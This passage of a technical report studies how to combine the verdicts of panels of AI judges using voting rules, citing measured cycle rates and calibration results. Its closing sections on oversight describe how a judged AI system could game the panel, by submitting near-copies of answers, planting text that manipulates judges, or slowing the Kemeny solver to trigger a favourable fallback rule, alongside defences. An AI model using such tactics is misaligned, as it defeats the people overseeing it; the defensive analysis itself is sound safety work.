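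The default fails if the judges share a bias stronger than their response to quality, because the method would then treat the bias as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of items that people have rated. Kohli argues that methods like this one can't overcome the shortage of independent information, but didn't test it.

A developer with some correct labels can also calibrate the panel, adjusting its stated probabilities so that, for example, answers given an 80% chance are correct 80% of the time. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found that this worked better with the whole panel than with only the most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2, a harder version of RewardBench, the log-loss was 0.006 for all 174 judges and 0.013 for the best five. Log-loss penalises confident errors, so lower is better. In theory, a judge who is right 30% of the time is as useful as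 one who is right 70% of the time, once the developer knows to reverse its verdicts.

These figures are surprisingly good. On another benchmark, JudgeBench, the calibrated panel had a log-loss of 0.016, equivalent to giving the correct answer a probability of about 98% every time. Before calibration, it chose the correct answer only 74% of the time. Rescaling one score can't normally add so much information if the correct answer is equally likely to be in either position, so the correct answers may mostly have had the same label in the data. Li's uncalibrated results are more relevant for choosing an answer, and they favour dropping weak judges, because the best three of the 38 judges on JudgeBench were right 80% of the time.

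### What shared errors mean for the choice of rule

The statistical argument for Kemeny's rule depends on adding up margins. It still holds if shared errors weaken all margins in proportion, because the Kemeny ranking is the same for every value of p. But shared errors may weaken the largest majorities most. In the five-judge example, the Kemeny ranking reverses three 3–2 results to preserve d's 5–0 win over a. If errors are independent and a 3–2 result gives odds of 3 to 1, three such results give 27 to 1 and a 5–0 result gives 243 to 1. If shared errors reduce the odds from the 5–0 result to less than 27 to 1, the order a, b, c, d becomes more likely than Kemeny's.

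Maximin, Schulze's rule and ranked pairs use only the order of the margins, so their choices don't depend on how much more a 5–0 result is worth than a 3–2 one. They require only that a larger majority be better evidence, which was roughly true in Kohli's results.

The same bias can also affect many pairwise comparisons, as when most judges overrate long answers. If that makes a wrong answer the Condorcet winner, even the exact Kemeny ranking will put it first.

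Better judges or better weights help both fast and slow rules. For each pair of answers, a developer can use a method that accounts for dependence between judges to estimate the probability that one answer is better, then convert that probability to log odds. The log odds can replace the margins in Schulze's rule as easily as in Kemeny's. To check whether a panel needs such a method, the developer can measure its effective number of judges on items with known answers. In Kohli's tests, this estimate settled after about 200 to 300 items.

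## Results measured on AI judges

The choice between Kemeny's rule and a faster Condorcet-consistent one matters only when there is no Condorcet winner. Researchers have measured how often a single AI judge's verdicts contradict each other, but they have rarely compared the rules directly on AI judges' verdicts.

### Counting cycles

The simplest measure counts cycles of three answers. A tournament without any has no longer cycles either. If three answers don't form a cycle, exactly one of them beats the other two. An answer with w wins does so in w(w − 1)/2 sets of three, so for n answers:

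cycles of three = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all answers

Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940 to test how reliable human judges were. Their coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of this count to its largest possible value, so it is 1 when there are no cycles. In the example with five judges, the four answers have 2, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so two of the four sets of three form cycles. That is the most possible with four answers, so the coefficient is 0. With many answers, at most about a quarter of the sets of three can form cycles, which is also the average share when a coin flip decides every arrow.

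### How often single judges contradict themselves

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo to compare AI models' responses to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a standard benchmark. They showed the judges each pair in both orders and averaged the judges' stated probabilities. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models formed a cycle on 0.25% of the instructions when the models differed widely in quality and on 2.9% when they were close in quality. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate ranged from 0.25% to 2.0%.

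The paper's main figures are higher, at 4.0% to 8.5% for GPT-4-Turbo and 21% to 23% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, because they also include inconsistent ties, such as a beating b when both tie with c. An averaged probability between 47.5% and 52.5% counts as a tie. GPT-3.5-Turbo has many ties because the order of the responses changed at least one of its three preferences on more than 96% of instructions, so its low rate of true cycles is not evidence of good judgment. Xu and colleagues suggest that other fixed biases, such as a preference for longer responses, determine its verdicts once the effect of order is averaged out.

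In a test with three similar models, asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason step by step made its preferences less dependent on order but raised the number of instructions with cyclic preferences from 23 to 47. Giving it a checklist of criteria left the number at 23.

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models compared pairs of people seeking help with housing, or pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department, and chose who should have priority. Each data set had 325 to 698 people, and the models compared a random 40% of the pairs. Only 6.4% of the sets of three were therefore fully compared, but that is still more than 300,000 sets in the smallest data set. The coefficients of consistency ranged from 0.79 to 0.93, so about 2% to 5% of the sets formed cycles. The judges in Guan and Du's knockout tests formed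 cycles in 2% to 11% of sets.

A judge with few cycles doesn't necessarily give stable rankings. Llama had the fewest cycles on all four data sets, but Qwen's rankings changed least when the team repeated the process with a new sample of pairs, though its lead was tiny on two of the data sets.

### What these rates imply for the Smith set

Pokharel and colleagues report that the cycle rate stayed roughly constant as the number of people grew. They contrast this with a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which neighbours in the true order always differ in strength by the same amount. In that model, adding options widens the range of strengths, so most sets of three contain options that are far apart, and the cycle rate with n options falls in proportion to 1/n².

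The test was almost certain to show a constant rate, because the smaller groups were random subsets of the same people, and a random subset has the same expected cycle rate as the full set. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts a constant rate if new answers come from the same source as the old ones, since they then fill in the existing range of quality instead of extending it. This is usually the case when a developer draws more answers from one AI model, so it is still reasonable to expect a constant rate.

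A constant cycle rate forces many answers into the same component, because every cycle lies inside one component and a component of k answers contains at most k(k² − 1)/24 three-answer cycles. If 2% of the triples among 100 answers are cycles, there are 3,234 cycles, so some component must have at least 30 answers. At 5%, some component must have at least 46.

That component need not be the Smith set, because it could consist of mediocre answers that all lose to a Condorcet winner. The earlier noise model, in which each arrow contradicts a true order with probability p, gives a rough estimate of how likely a Condorcet winner is. Three answers form a cycle if only the arrow between the best and the worst is reversed, or if only the other two are. The probability of a cycle is p(1 − p)² + p²(1 − p) = p(1 − p), so cycle rates of 2% and 5% correspond to a p of about 2.0% and 5.3%. The table shows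 the resulting chance of a Condorcet winner.

| Sets of three that form cycles | 4 answers | 16 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96% | 75% | 13% |
| 5% | 90% | 47% | 0.5% |

The choice of rule would rarely matter with four answers but would matter most of the time with a hundred. The random-tournament theorems imply that, if p stays fixed as the number of answers grows, the Smith set eventually contains every answer. The model is pessimistic in that the worst answer is as likely to beat the best as it is to beat the answer ranked just above it. Xu and colleagues found that cycles were more common among similar AI models.

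### From one judge to a panel

These rates are for single judges, and a panel's majority verdicts could have far fewer cycles. Suppose five judges follow the same underlying order, and each contradicts it on 5.3% of pairs. If they do so independently, the majority contradicts the order on 0.14% of pairs, and a hundred answers have a Condorcet winner 88% of the time. If all five contradict it on the same pairs, the chance of a Condorcet winner stays at 0.5%, the same as for a single judge. Judges who are each consistent but follow different orders can also create new cycles, as in Condorcet's original example.

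Xu et al. and Pokharel et al. measured one judge at a time. Qian et al. write that inconsistencies tend to average out across judges, but they give no cycle rate for the panel. None of the three studies used a frontier model from 2026 as a judge, so they don't show how often a panel of strong modern judges lacks a Condorcet winner.

Some published cycle rates for single judges are also hard to interpret. Qian and colleagues report an average of 0.44 for one aspect of dialogue quality, where the judges compared six responses at a time. Six responses contain 20 sets of three, and at most 8 of these (0.40) can form cycles if each pair has one winner, so the figure can't be just the share of sets that form cycles. It may include pairs on which the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses.

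The closest evidence on combined verdicts comes from Xu and colleagues, who compared 20 models by averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. No three models formed a cycle. When they used one randomly chosen call for each comparison, a cycle appeared among Qwen1.5-72B, Yi-34B and Claude 3 Opus. Combining many verdicts seems to remove cycles, but an average over a whole benchmark contains far more verdicts than five judges give on one pair of answers.

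### Ranking models without a fixed baseline

If no three of the 20 models form a cycle and no pair is exactly tied, all Condorcet-consistent rules choose the same winner. Other methods can still disagree. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks models by how often they beat a fixed baseline model. When Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same place in every ranking.

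This can happen without cycles because the win rates for two pairs of models don't determine the win rate for the third pair. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of comparisons with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. Under the Bradley–Terry model, GPT-4-Turbo should also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. GPT-4-Turbo therefore ties with GPT-4o in a direct comparison but ranks above it when Claude 3 Opus is the baseline.

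The team compared every pair of models and fit Bradley–Terry strengths to all the results at once. They tested the resulting ranking against the human one on Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). After corrections for response length, the Kendall correlation with the human ranking rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. This is equivalent to ordering 13 of the 190 model pairs differently from people, instead of 17.

To avoid comparing every pair, the team also designed a method inspired by Swiss-system tournaments, in which players meet opponents with similar results. The method first pairs each new model with a random opponent, then estimates the new model's strength, pairs it with the closest model it hasn't met, and repeats. Adding a model to a list of M others takes about log₂ M pairings. Ranking 20 models this way takes 65 pairings instead of 190, and the rankings matched the human one almost as well as those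 from comparing all pairs.

Each of those pairings averages the judge's preferences over the full set of instructions, so a single pairing provides a lot of information about a model's strength. A panel comparing answers to one question has only a few verdicts per pair, and early mistakes could match an answer with the wrong opponents. The method also skips most comparisons between models far apart in the ranking, so it can't confirm that its top choice is a Condorcet winner.

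### Weighting judges and removing cycles

The reliability parameter that Qian and colleagues add to the Bradley–Terry model changes how strongly each judge responds to a gap in strength. In their method, called BT-sigma, the probability that judge k prefers answer i to answer j is:

1 / (1 + e^((s_j − s_i)/σ_k))

Here s_i and s_j are the answers' strengths, and a smaller σ_k means that judge k prefers the stronger answer more consistently. If answer i is stronger than answer j by 1, a judge with σ_k = 0.5 prefers i with probability 88%, and a judge with σ_k = 2 prefers it with probability 62%. The method estimates all the strengths and σ values together. The resulting equations for the strengths weight each judge's probabilities in proportion to 1/σ_k.

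The team tested eight open models with at most 9 billion parameters on summaries and dialogue responses that people had scored. The method gave less weight to judges with more inconsistent verdicts, even though it never counts cycles. The table shows the average rank correlation with the human scores.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.452 | 0.546 |
| Bradley–Terry, wins and losses only | 0.473 | 0.573 |
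| Bradley–Terry, probabilities | 0.494 | 0.585 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 | 0.599 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B) | 0.504 | 0.637 |

BT-sigma improved on ordinary Bradley–Terry by about 0.01 in both cases. However, the panel only matched its best judge on summaries and did worse on dialogue, so choosing good judges could matter more than the method of combining their verdicts.

BT-sigma also needs the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible verdicts, which many commercial models don't provide. It gives more weight to consistent judges, so judges that consistently share a bias keep their weight. The experiments include no Condorcet-consistent rule, but a developer could multiply each judge's votes by 1/σ_k before computing the margins, and then use Schulze's rule or Kemeny's.

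Another approach removes the cycles before ranking. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators*, present PGED, which merges the preference graphs of several judges and then deletes arrows until no cycles remain. They used it on ten benchmarks to rank models, select responses and choose training data. With PGED, small judges such as Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B together outperformed the much larger Qwen2-72B. That comparison both replaces one judge with several and removes cycles, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either.

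Removing cycles by deleting the arrows with the smallest total margin is as hard as computing Kemeny's rule, because the two problems are the same. A fast heuristic may delete more than necessary, and the order that remains then depends on the heuristic.

### Kemeny, Copeland, Dodgson and Borda on the same rankings

In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rules. Six models from 2024, three versions of GPT-4o and three Claude models, answered the same questions. Each model then ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told which model wrote which. For every question, the team combined the six rankings with each rule and measured how well the result matched Chatbot Arena's ranking of the models. The table gives the results for a set of general questions written by GPT-4. Both correlations are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite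 ones.

| Rule | Mean Pearson | Standard deviation | Mean Kendall | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | 0.367 | 0.540 | 0.362 | 0.355 |
| Copeland | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.322 | 0.328 |
| Dodgson | 0.313 | 0.521 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
| Borda | 0.302 | 0.526 | 0.348 | 0.358 |

Kemeny's rule did best on one measure and Dodgson's on the other, but the gaps are small. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of six changes the Pearson correlation by 0.057, so Kemeny's lead of 0.025 over Copeland's rule is equivalent to less than one such swap in every two questions. The spread across questions is more than twenty times as large as that lead. The average ranks that the models gave themselves are all multiples of 1/48, which suggests that there were 48 questions and that each mean Pearson correlation has a standard error of about 0.08. The error in the difference between two rules would be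 smaller, because both were tested on the same questions, but the paper doesn't report it.

The results across data sets are stronger evidence for Kemeny's rule. Gao and colleagues repeated the comparison on seven existing benchmarks and three sets of questions written by GPT-4. Kemeny's mean Pearson correlation was higher than Copeland's on all ten, by 0.039 on average. Dodgson's rule beat Kemeny's on three of them.

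However, much of Kemeny's lead over Copeland's rule may come from implementation details. The paper also tests Kendall aggregation, which has the same objective as Kemeny's when every judge gives a complete ranking, but its mean was lower than Kemeny's on all ten sets. The average gap was 0.026, about two thirds of that lead. Two exact methods with the same objective can differ only in how they handle ties and missing rankings. Ties are likely because six judges can split 3–3 on a pair.

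The human reference is also a weak test for individual questions. Chatbot Arena gives one overall order of the models, but a lower-ranked model may write the best answer to a particular question. A rule that correctly put that answer first would score lower. The correlations also cover all six places, so they don't show how often the rules chose different winners or which rule's winner was better.

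Six answers can be ordered in only 720 ways, so computing an exact Kemeny ranking takes almost no time. A developer in this setting could use it whether or not the advantage is real. The experiment doesn't include Schulze's rule, ranked pairs or maximin, the fast rules most similar to Kemeny's.

Simulations by Pokharel and colleagues suggest that the quality of the verdicts matters much more than the rule for combining them. They simulated one verdict for each pair of 50 items, with Bradley–Terry noise, and ranked the items by number of wins (here the same as the Copeland score), by Bradley–Terry strength and by a method based on random walks. All three methods were almost equally accurate at every noise level.

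### Judges' own answers and missing comparisons

Because the six models judged their own answers, Gao and colleagues could also measure self-preference. On the general questions, Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked itself 3.02 on average, while the other models ranked it 3.93. Removing its own vote moved its average place in the Kemeny ranking only from 3.98 to 4.02, so one biased vote among six had little effect. The team ran this check only with Kemeny's rule, so it doesn't show whether the effect would have been as small under Copeland's rule.

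In another test, each judge ranked only three answers instead of six, which cut the pairwise verdicts from 90 to 18, or just over one per pair of answers. The team chose the groups of three so that chains of comparisons still connected all the answers. The test used six different models, from the Qwen and DeepSeek families, and again only Kemeny's rule. On four benchmarks, the correlations with human rankings had much the same distribution as with full rankings.

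This suggests that panels can skip many comparisons, but the result only covers agreement with a general ranking of models. With so few verdicts per pair, one judge's mistake can decide a majority, so the panel may be more likely to miss the best answer to a particular question. Copeland's rule could lose more accuracy than Kemeny's, because it ignores the margins and many pairs would have no verdict.

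### Choosing a rule by its consistency

A developer could also use the verdicts to choose the rule. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (Berker, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing the rule whose output would change least if someone collected the judgments again. The method divides the judges into two groups at random, applies each candidate rule to both groups, and counts the pairs of answers that the two rankings order differently. A pair that is tied in either ranking counts as half a disagreement, because otherwise a rule that always declared a tie would look perfectly consistent. The method picks the rule with the lowest average disagreement over the possible divisions.

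It is NP-complete to decide whether some rule that gives points for each place in a ranking can make the two groups agree completely. In practice, the method compares a short list of rules on a sample of random divisions, which is fast. The developer can limit the list to rules with properties they want, such as Condorcet consistency.

Five judges are too few for this to work well on a single question. If a coin flip assigns each judge to a group, one of the two groups is empty one time in sixteen. Even a balanced division can change the winner under every rule. In the example, c is the Condorcet winner when only judges 4 and 5 are counted. When only judges 1, 2 and 3 are counted, d wins under Kemeny, and a and b tie under Copeland.

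A developer could average the disagreement over many questions and use the same rule for all of them. This would reduce the noise but still measure consistency, not accuracy. If all the judges prefer long answers, both groups will too, and a rule that follows this bias will score well. A few hundred questions with known answers would let the developer compare how often each rule chooses the right answer.

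## Duplicate answers, corrupted judges and checking the result

In oversight, the AI system being judged may write the answers itself. A rule that does well on typical panels is not enough in that case, because the system can search for unusual panels on which the rule fails. It might submit copies of an answer, or learn which wording persuades a particular judge. The developer also needs a way to check the announced winner, especially if another AI system computed it.

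### Winning with copies

Suppose x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, so Copeland's rule ties all three. Someone then replaces y with three near-copies. Each copy loses to x and beats z, as y did, and the copies beat one another in a cycle.

| Answer | Beats | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|
| x | y1, y2, y3 | 3 |
| y1 | y2, z | 2 |
| y2 | y3, z | 2 |
| y3 | y1, z | 2 |
| z | x | 1 |

Copeland's rule now picks x alone. A system that wrote x can therefore win by copying an answer that x beats. Copying x would make z the winner, with three wins. The uncovered set still contains x, z and the copies of y, since each answer can reach every other within two steps.

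Three panels from earlier sections show the same weakness in other rules, because each contains answers that every judge ranks next to one another.

- **Borda count.** Three judges rank x, y, z and two rank y, z, x. If z is a weaker copy of y, then x would win 3–2 without it, but y wins with it.
- **Maximin.** In the panel of nine judges, x, y and z could be copies of one answer, which beats w 5–4. The copies beat one another 6–3, so maximin picks w.
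- **Kemeny's rule.** In the panel of thirteen judges, c could be a weaker copy of b. As noted earlier, Kemeny's rule picks a when c is present and d when it isn't.

The Borda count's fault is the most worrying in practice, because a system can improve its answer's ranking just by adding a slightly worse version of that answer. The Bradley–Terry model has the same fault whenever it ranks answers as the Borda count does.

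Copies also appear when nobody is trying to manipulate the result, since a developer who draws a hundred answers from one model will get many that are nearly the same. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) notes that earlier researchers recommended protecting preference training against clones for this reason.

### Two standards for handling clones

Clones are answers that every judge ranks consecutively, in any order. Nicolaus Tideman defined independence of clones in 1987. Under a rule with this property, adding or removing a clone never changes whether some member of the clone set wins, or whether any particular answer outside it wins.

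Composition-consistency also governs which clone wins. A composition-consistent rule gives the same winners whether it is applied once to all the answers or in two stages, first to the clone sets, each treated as a single option, and then to the answers inside each winning set. Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) prove in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that this property is stronger than independence of clones.

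| Rule | Independent of clones | Composition-consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Uncovered set, minimal covering set, Banks set | yes | yes |
| Maximal lotteries | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs, one judge's ranking breaks ties | yes | yes |
| Schulze's rule, Smith set | yes | no |
| Ranked pairs, all tie-breaking orders | no | no |
| Copeland, maximin, Borda, Kemeny, Dodgson | no | no |

*Cloning in Elections* (2014) collects the results for tournament solutions, and Schulze proves independence of clones for his own rule. The entry for the uncovered set assumes an odd number of judges. Berker and colleagues show that when some pairs are tied, one common definition of the set keeps both properties, but another isn't even independent of clones.

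The difference between the two standards matters if a system submits a sound answer together with a near-copy that contains a hidden flaw. Berker and colleagues give an example with fifteen judges, in which y and y′ are clones:

| Number of judges | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 6 | y, y′, x, z |
| 5 | z, y′, y, x |
| 2 | x, z, y, y′ |
| 2 | x, z, y′, y |

Both clones beat x by 11–4, x beats z by 10–5, and z beats both clones by 9–6. Eight of the fifteen judges prefer y to y′, but Schulze's rule ties the two. A path of strength 3 leads from each to the other through x and z, and this outweighs the direct margin of 1. A random tie-break would pick y′ half the time. Ranked pairs skips z's wins over the clones, locks in y over y′ and picks y.

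When ranked pairs orders tied verdicts at random, adding a copy of one answer can change another answer's chance of winning. In Condorcet's three-judge example, all margins are 1 and each answer wins a third of the time. If someone adds a copy of y that every judge ranks just below y, x's chance rises to one half, because there are more ways to lock in a path from x to z before the rule reaches z's win over x.

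The developer can avoid this by drawing one judge at random and letting that judge's ranking settle every tie. Copies can't change which outsider wins under any one judge's tie-breaks, so they can't change an outsider's chance of winning when the judge is drawn at random. This method requires a judge whose verdicts form a ranking.

### Tie-breaks that bring the problem back

The uncovered set has a single member only when there is a Condorcet winner, so the developer usually needs a tie-break, which can undo the protection. In the example with three copies of y, all five answers are uncovered, and choosing the one with the highest Copeland score gives x again.

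Breaking ties by margin of victory also fails here. *Margin of Victory in Tournaments* shows that this measure need not follow Copeland scores, but x still wins in this case, because removing it from the uncovered set requires reversing two arrows, while removing any other answer requires reversing only one. A uniform random draw has the opposite fault, because it raises y's chance from one third to three fifths.

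If all margins are equal, the maximal lottery gives x and z a third each, as before, and splits y's third evenly among the copies. Khalaf and colleagues prove a stronger property for their robust lotteries, which also covers copies weaker than the original. Moving probability from a weaker copy to the original never lowers the guaranteed result, so adding the weaker copy can't reduce the probability of other answers. The same argument works for the ordinary maximal lottery.

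Another remedy is to group the clones first. Berker and colleagues' method finds all the clone sets, including those nested inside others, and applies a chosen rule level by level. This makes any rule that treats answers alike composition-consistent. It preserves Condorcet consistency and takes polynomial time if the original rule does. But it can break monotonicity, because changing a verdict may change which answers count as clones.

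### Near-copies are harder to handle

These guarantees apply to perfect clones. If one of five judges ranks another answer between two near-copies, the two are no longer clones, and a method that groups clones will treat them as unrelated.

In *Independence of Approximate Clones*, Delemazure (2026) measures how close two options are to being perfect copies by the share of voters who don't rank them consecutively and by the average number of options between them. With four or more candidates, ranked pairs and Schulze's rule can both fail however close the copies are, unless they are perfect. With three candidates, a weaker guarantee holds if few enough voters separate the copies. That helps little with a panel of five, where one such judge is 20% of the voters.

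Results from real votes are more encouraging. Delemazure removed near-clones from Scottish local elections, figure-skating results and votes in small deliberating juries. The closer two options were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner, especially under rules that are independent of perfect clones. But none of those candidates was trying to exploit the rule, and an AI system could search for the rare near-copy that does change the result.

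### One corrupted judge

A judge can fail because an answer contains text that manipulates it, because someone has tampered with the judge, or because its output is malformed. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies how such failures affect a panel that averages scores. One corrupted judge can move the average by any amount, whatever the size of the panel. In a panel of five, one score that is 100 points too high raises the average by 20 points, and in a panel of fifty, one that is 1,000 points too high does the same.

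Their remedy is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from the judges' scores. It tolerates corruption in almost half the panel. The team tested it with 13 open-weight judges on three benchmarks, replacing up to half the scores with corrupted ones. Compared with the average, it reduced error by up to three orders of magnitude when the false scores could lie far outside the scale. When the false score for each quality was placed at a random end of the scale, the advantage was about 19%. With ordinary unbiased noise, the average was better.

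The largest gains therefore come with a fault that a developer can also prevent by rejecting impossible scores. With that check, one judge in five can move the average by at most two points on a scale from 0 to 10. But some failures produce scores within the scale. The software recorded zeros when a judge's output was unreadable, which happened in 0.6% of cases on one benchmark and 3.4% on another. The smallest judge failed on 33% of multilingual prompts.

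Majority verdicts already have some of this protection. The majority verdict is the median of the votes if a vote for the first answer counts as 1 and a vote for the second counts as 0. Each judge has one vote per pair, so a corrupted judge in a panel of five decides a pair only if the other four split 2–2. But it can decide every pair on which they do. If the other judges are independent and right 75% of the time, they split evenly on 21% of pairs, which is about 1,040 of the 4,950 pairs among a hundred answers.

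The same trick may also fool several judges, particularly if they share the errors described earlier. A text that exploits a weakness common to three of five judges defeats both majority voting and the geometric median.

### How many changes remove a winner

The margin of victory measures how secure a result is. Researchers count it in reversed arrows, changed verdicts, or whole judges, as in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012).

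*Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting* (2026) shows that ⌊m/2⌋ + 1 changed voters are enough to unseat a Condorcet winner, where m is its smallest margin over any rival and ⌊m/2⌋ is half of m rounded down. With an odd panel, fewer changed judges can't unseat it under any Condorcet-consistent rule, including Kemeny's and the fast rules, because it still beats every rival. In a panel of five, for example, no single judge can unseat an answer that beats every rival at least 4–1.

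*Refining Tournament Solutions via Margin of Victory* (Brill, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Suksompong, 2019) proves limits for several tournament solutions when an answer wins without being a Condorcet winner. The table shows the most arrows an attacker could need to reverse under each solution in a tournament of a hundred answers.

| Set | To remove a winner | To add a loser |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland winners | 50 | 98 |
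| Uncovered set | 50 | 7 |
| Smith set | 50 | 1 |

The 50 comes from making some rival a Condorcet winner. One of the other 99 answers beats at least 49 of the remaining 98, so reversing at most 50 arrows makes it beat every other answer. Many winners can be displaced with far fewer reversals. If two answers tie for the highest Copeland score, reversing one arrow is enough to remove either of them from the winning set.

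The last column matters if the developer draws at random from the set. An attacker can put a losing answer into the Smith set by making it beat one well-chosen answer, which can reach all the others within two steps. Putting it into the uncovered set takes up to log₂ n reversals, rounded up, because it must beat a group of answers that together beat all the rest.

Counting changed verdicts is more informative because it accounts for the size of each majority. Döring and Peters (2024), in *Margin of Victory for Weighted Tournament Solutions*, study this version for Split Cycle, the rule that selects every answer that is immune to majority complaints. A polynomial-time method finds the fewest verdict changes that remove a winner, but finding the fewest that add a losing answer to the winners is NP-complete.

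In the example with five judges and four answers, Kemeny's rule and Schulze's rule both choose c, but c is less secure under Kemeny's. If judge 4 switches from c to b, the order c, d, a, b contradicts 12 verdicts, while the best order starting with b and the best starting with d each contradict only 11, so c is no longer a Kemeny winner. Under Schulze's rule, the same change leaves c tied with b and d, and it takes two changed verdicts to remove c from the winners. This single example doesn't show that Schulze's rule is more secure in general. A developer can run the same test on any panel and, if changing one verdict could change the winner, ask a person to decide.

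### Short evidence for a winner

An auditor who has all the verdicts can rerun any fast rule. If the auditor doubts the verdicts and has to recheck them with people or other judges, it helps to know which ones the result depends on.

One path of at most two steps from an answer to each rival is enough to show that the answer is uncovered. *Explaining Tournament Solutions with Minimal Supports* (Contet, Grandi and Mengin, 2025) proves that n − 1 arrows are always enough for n answers, because the paths can share arrows. In the four-answer example, three arrows prove that a is uncovered, whatever the results for the other three pairs: a beats b, a beats c, and b beats d.

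The table gives the smallest number of individual verdicts that guarantees a winner's place among a hundred answers with five judges. A majority requires three agreeing verdicts. The full panel gives 24,750 verdicts, and the number needed depends on what those verdicts are.

| Rule | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Smith set | 297 | 297 |
| Uncovered set | 297 | 297 |
| Maximin | 297 | 495 |
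| Copeland | 297 | 14,553 |
| Borda count | 491 | 24,453 |

Copeland's rule and the Borda count can need far more evidence because the auditor must confirm that no rival scored higher. Polynomial-time methods find the smallest set of evidence for all five rules, but the problem is NP-complete for the weighted uncovered set.

Contet, Grandi and Mengin (2026), in *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions*, explain instead why an answer lost. For the uncovered set, n − 1 arrows are again enough. In the example, the arrows from b to c, b to d and a to c rule out c. Copeland's rule needs at most n arrows, and it can be enough to show that the answer lost more than half of its comparisons, since some answer always wins at least half. A person who suspects that the panel rejected a correct answer can recheck this short list of verdicts, and the rejection stands if they are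 all correct.

### Setting rival solvers against each other

Confirming a Kemeny ranking is coNP-complete, so a correct one may have no short proof, but a better ranking is enough to refute a false claim. In the example, if a solver announces d, a, b, c as the best order, anyone can respond with c, d, a, b. An auditor then only has to count the verdicts each order contradicts, which is 12 for the solver's order and 11 for the alternative.

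This suggests a way to use solvers that the developer doesn't fully trust. One solver publishes a ranking, and others earn a reward for finding a better one. The auditor never has to solve the hard problem. The idea follows from the definition of Kemeny's rule but has not been tested on judge panels. If no rival finds a better ranking, a better one may still exist. The rivals may all use the same heuristic or be copies of one AI model that is biased toward the current winner.

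A better ranking also doesn't always refute the claimed winner, because it may put the same answer first. If it puts a different answer first, the first solver has to produce a ranking that starts with the claimed winner and scores at least as well. Otherwise, the new answer becomes the provisional winner.

Some panels do have a short proof that an order is optimal. In the example, the order c, d, a, b reverses arrows with a total margin of 3. The majority tournament contains three cycles: a, b, d; a, c, d; and a, b, c, d. Every order must reverse at least one arrow in each cycle. Each arrow's margin is at least the number of these cycles that contain it, so reversing an arrow adds at least 1 to the total for every cycle it breaks. Every order therefore reverses a total margin of at least 3, so c, d, a, b is optimal.

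A similar proof exists whenever the linear program from the integer-programming method has a whole-number solution, because linear programming supplies a matching lower bound that an auditor can check quickly. A developer could require the solver to provide this bound. If the bound is below the ranking's score, the gap shows how far that score could be from the best possible one.

### Making Kemeny's rule slow on purpose

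An AI system might also try to make the exact calculation take too long. The hardness proofs show that difficult panels can be constructed, but the smallest one Madarasi constructs has tens of thousands of answers, and the majority verdict on every pair of answers must follow a detailed plan. A system that only writes the answers would find it very hard to control that many verdicts.

With up to about 30 answers, corrupted judges could not slow the Kemeny computation by planning their verdicts, because dynamic programming does the same amount of work for a given number of answers, whatever the verdicts are.

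With a hundred answers, a simpler attack is to slow the computation by submitting many answers that are hard to tell apart. This could work because the slowest cases in practice had few judges and rankings close to random. A corrupted judge that votes at random would add to the effect.

Splitting the answers into components is also fragile. If the majority verdicts put a hundred answers in a perfect order, each answer is its own component. Reversing only the verdict between the first and the last puts all hundred in the Smith set, and dynamic programming has about 10^30 subsets to consider instead of a hundred. An integer-programming solver would still handle this panel easily, because the original order remains optimal. The attack needs many upsets to slow a good solver.

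The obvious defence is to set a time limit and switch to a fast rule when it runs out. This guarantees an answer, but it could let a system influence which rule is used. In the panel of thirteen judges, Kemeny's rule picks a, while Schulze's rule and ranked pairs pick d. A system that wrote d would gain by adding answers that slow the Kemeny solver past the limit, as long as they don't change the fast rule's choice. The combined procedure also has weaknesses from both rules, including Kemeny's sensitivity to clones. And if the limit is in seconds, the winner may depend on how busy the computer was, so an auditor might not be able to reproduce the result.

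The developer can remove this choice by committing to a rule before seeing any verdicts, such as Kemeny's for up to 30 answers and Schulze's for more. The system then can't change which rule applies by influencing the judges, provided the developer also decides how many answers the system may submit.
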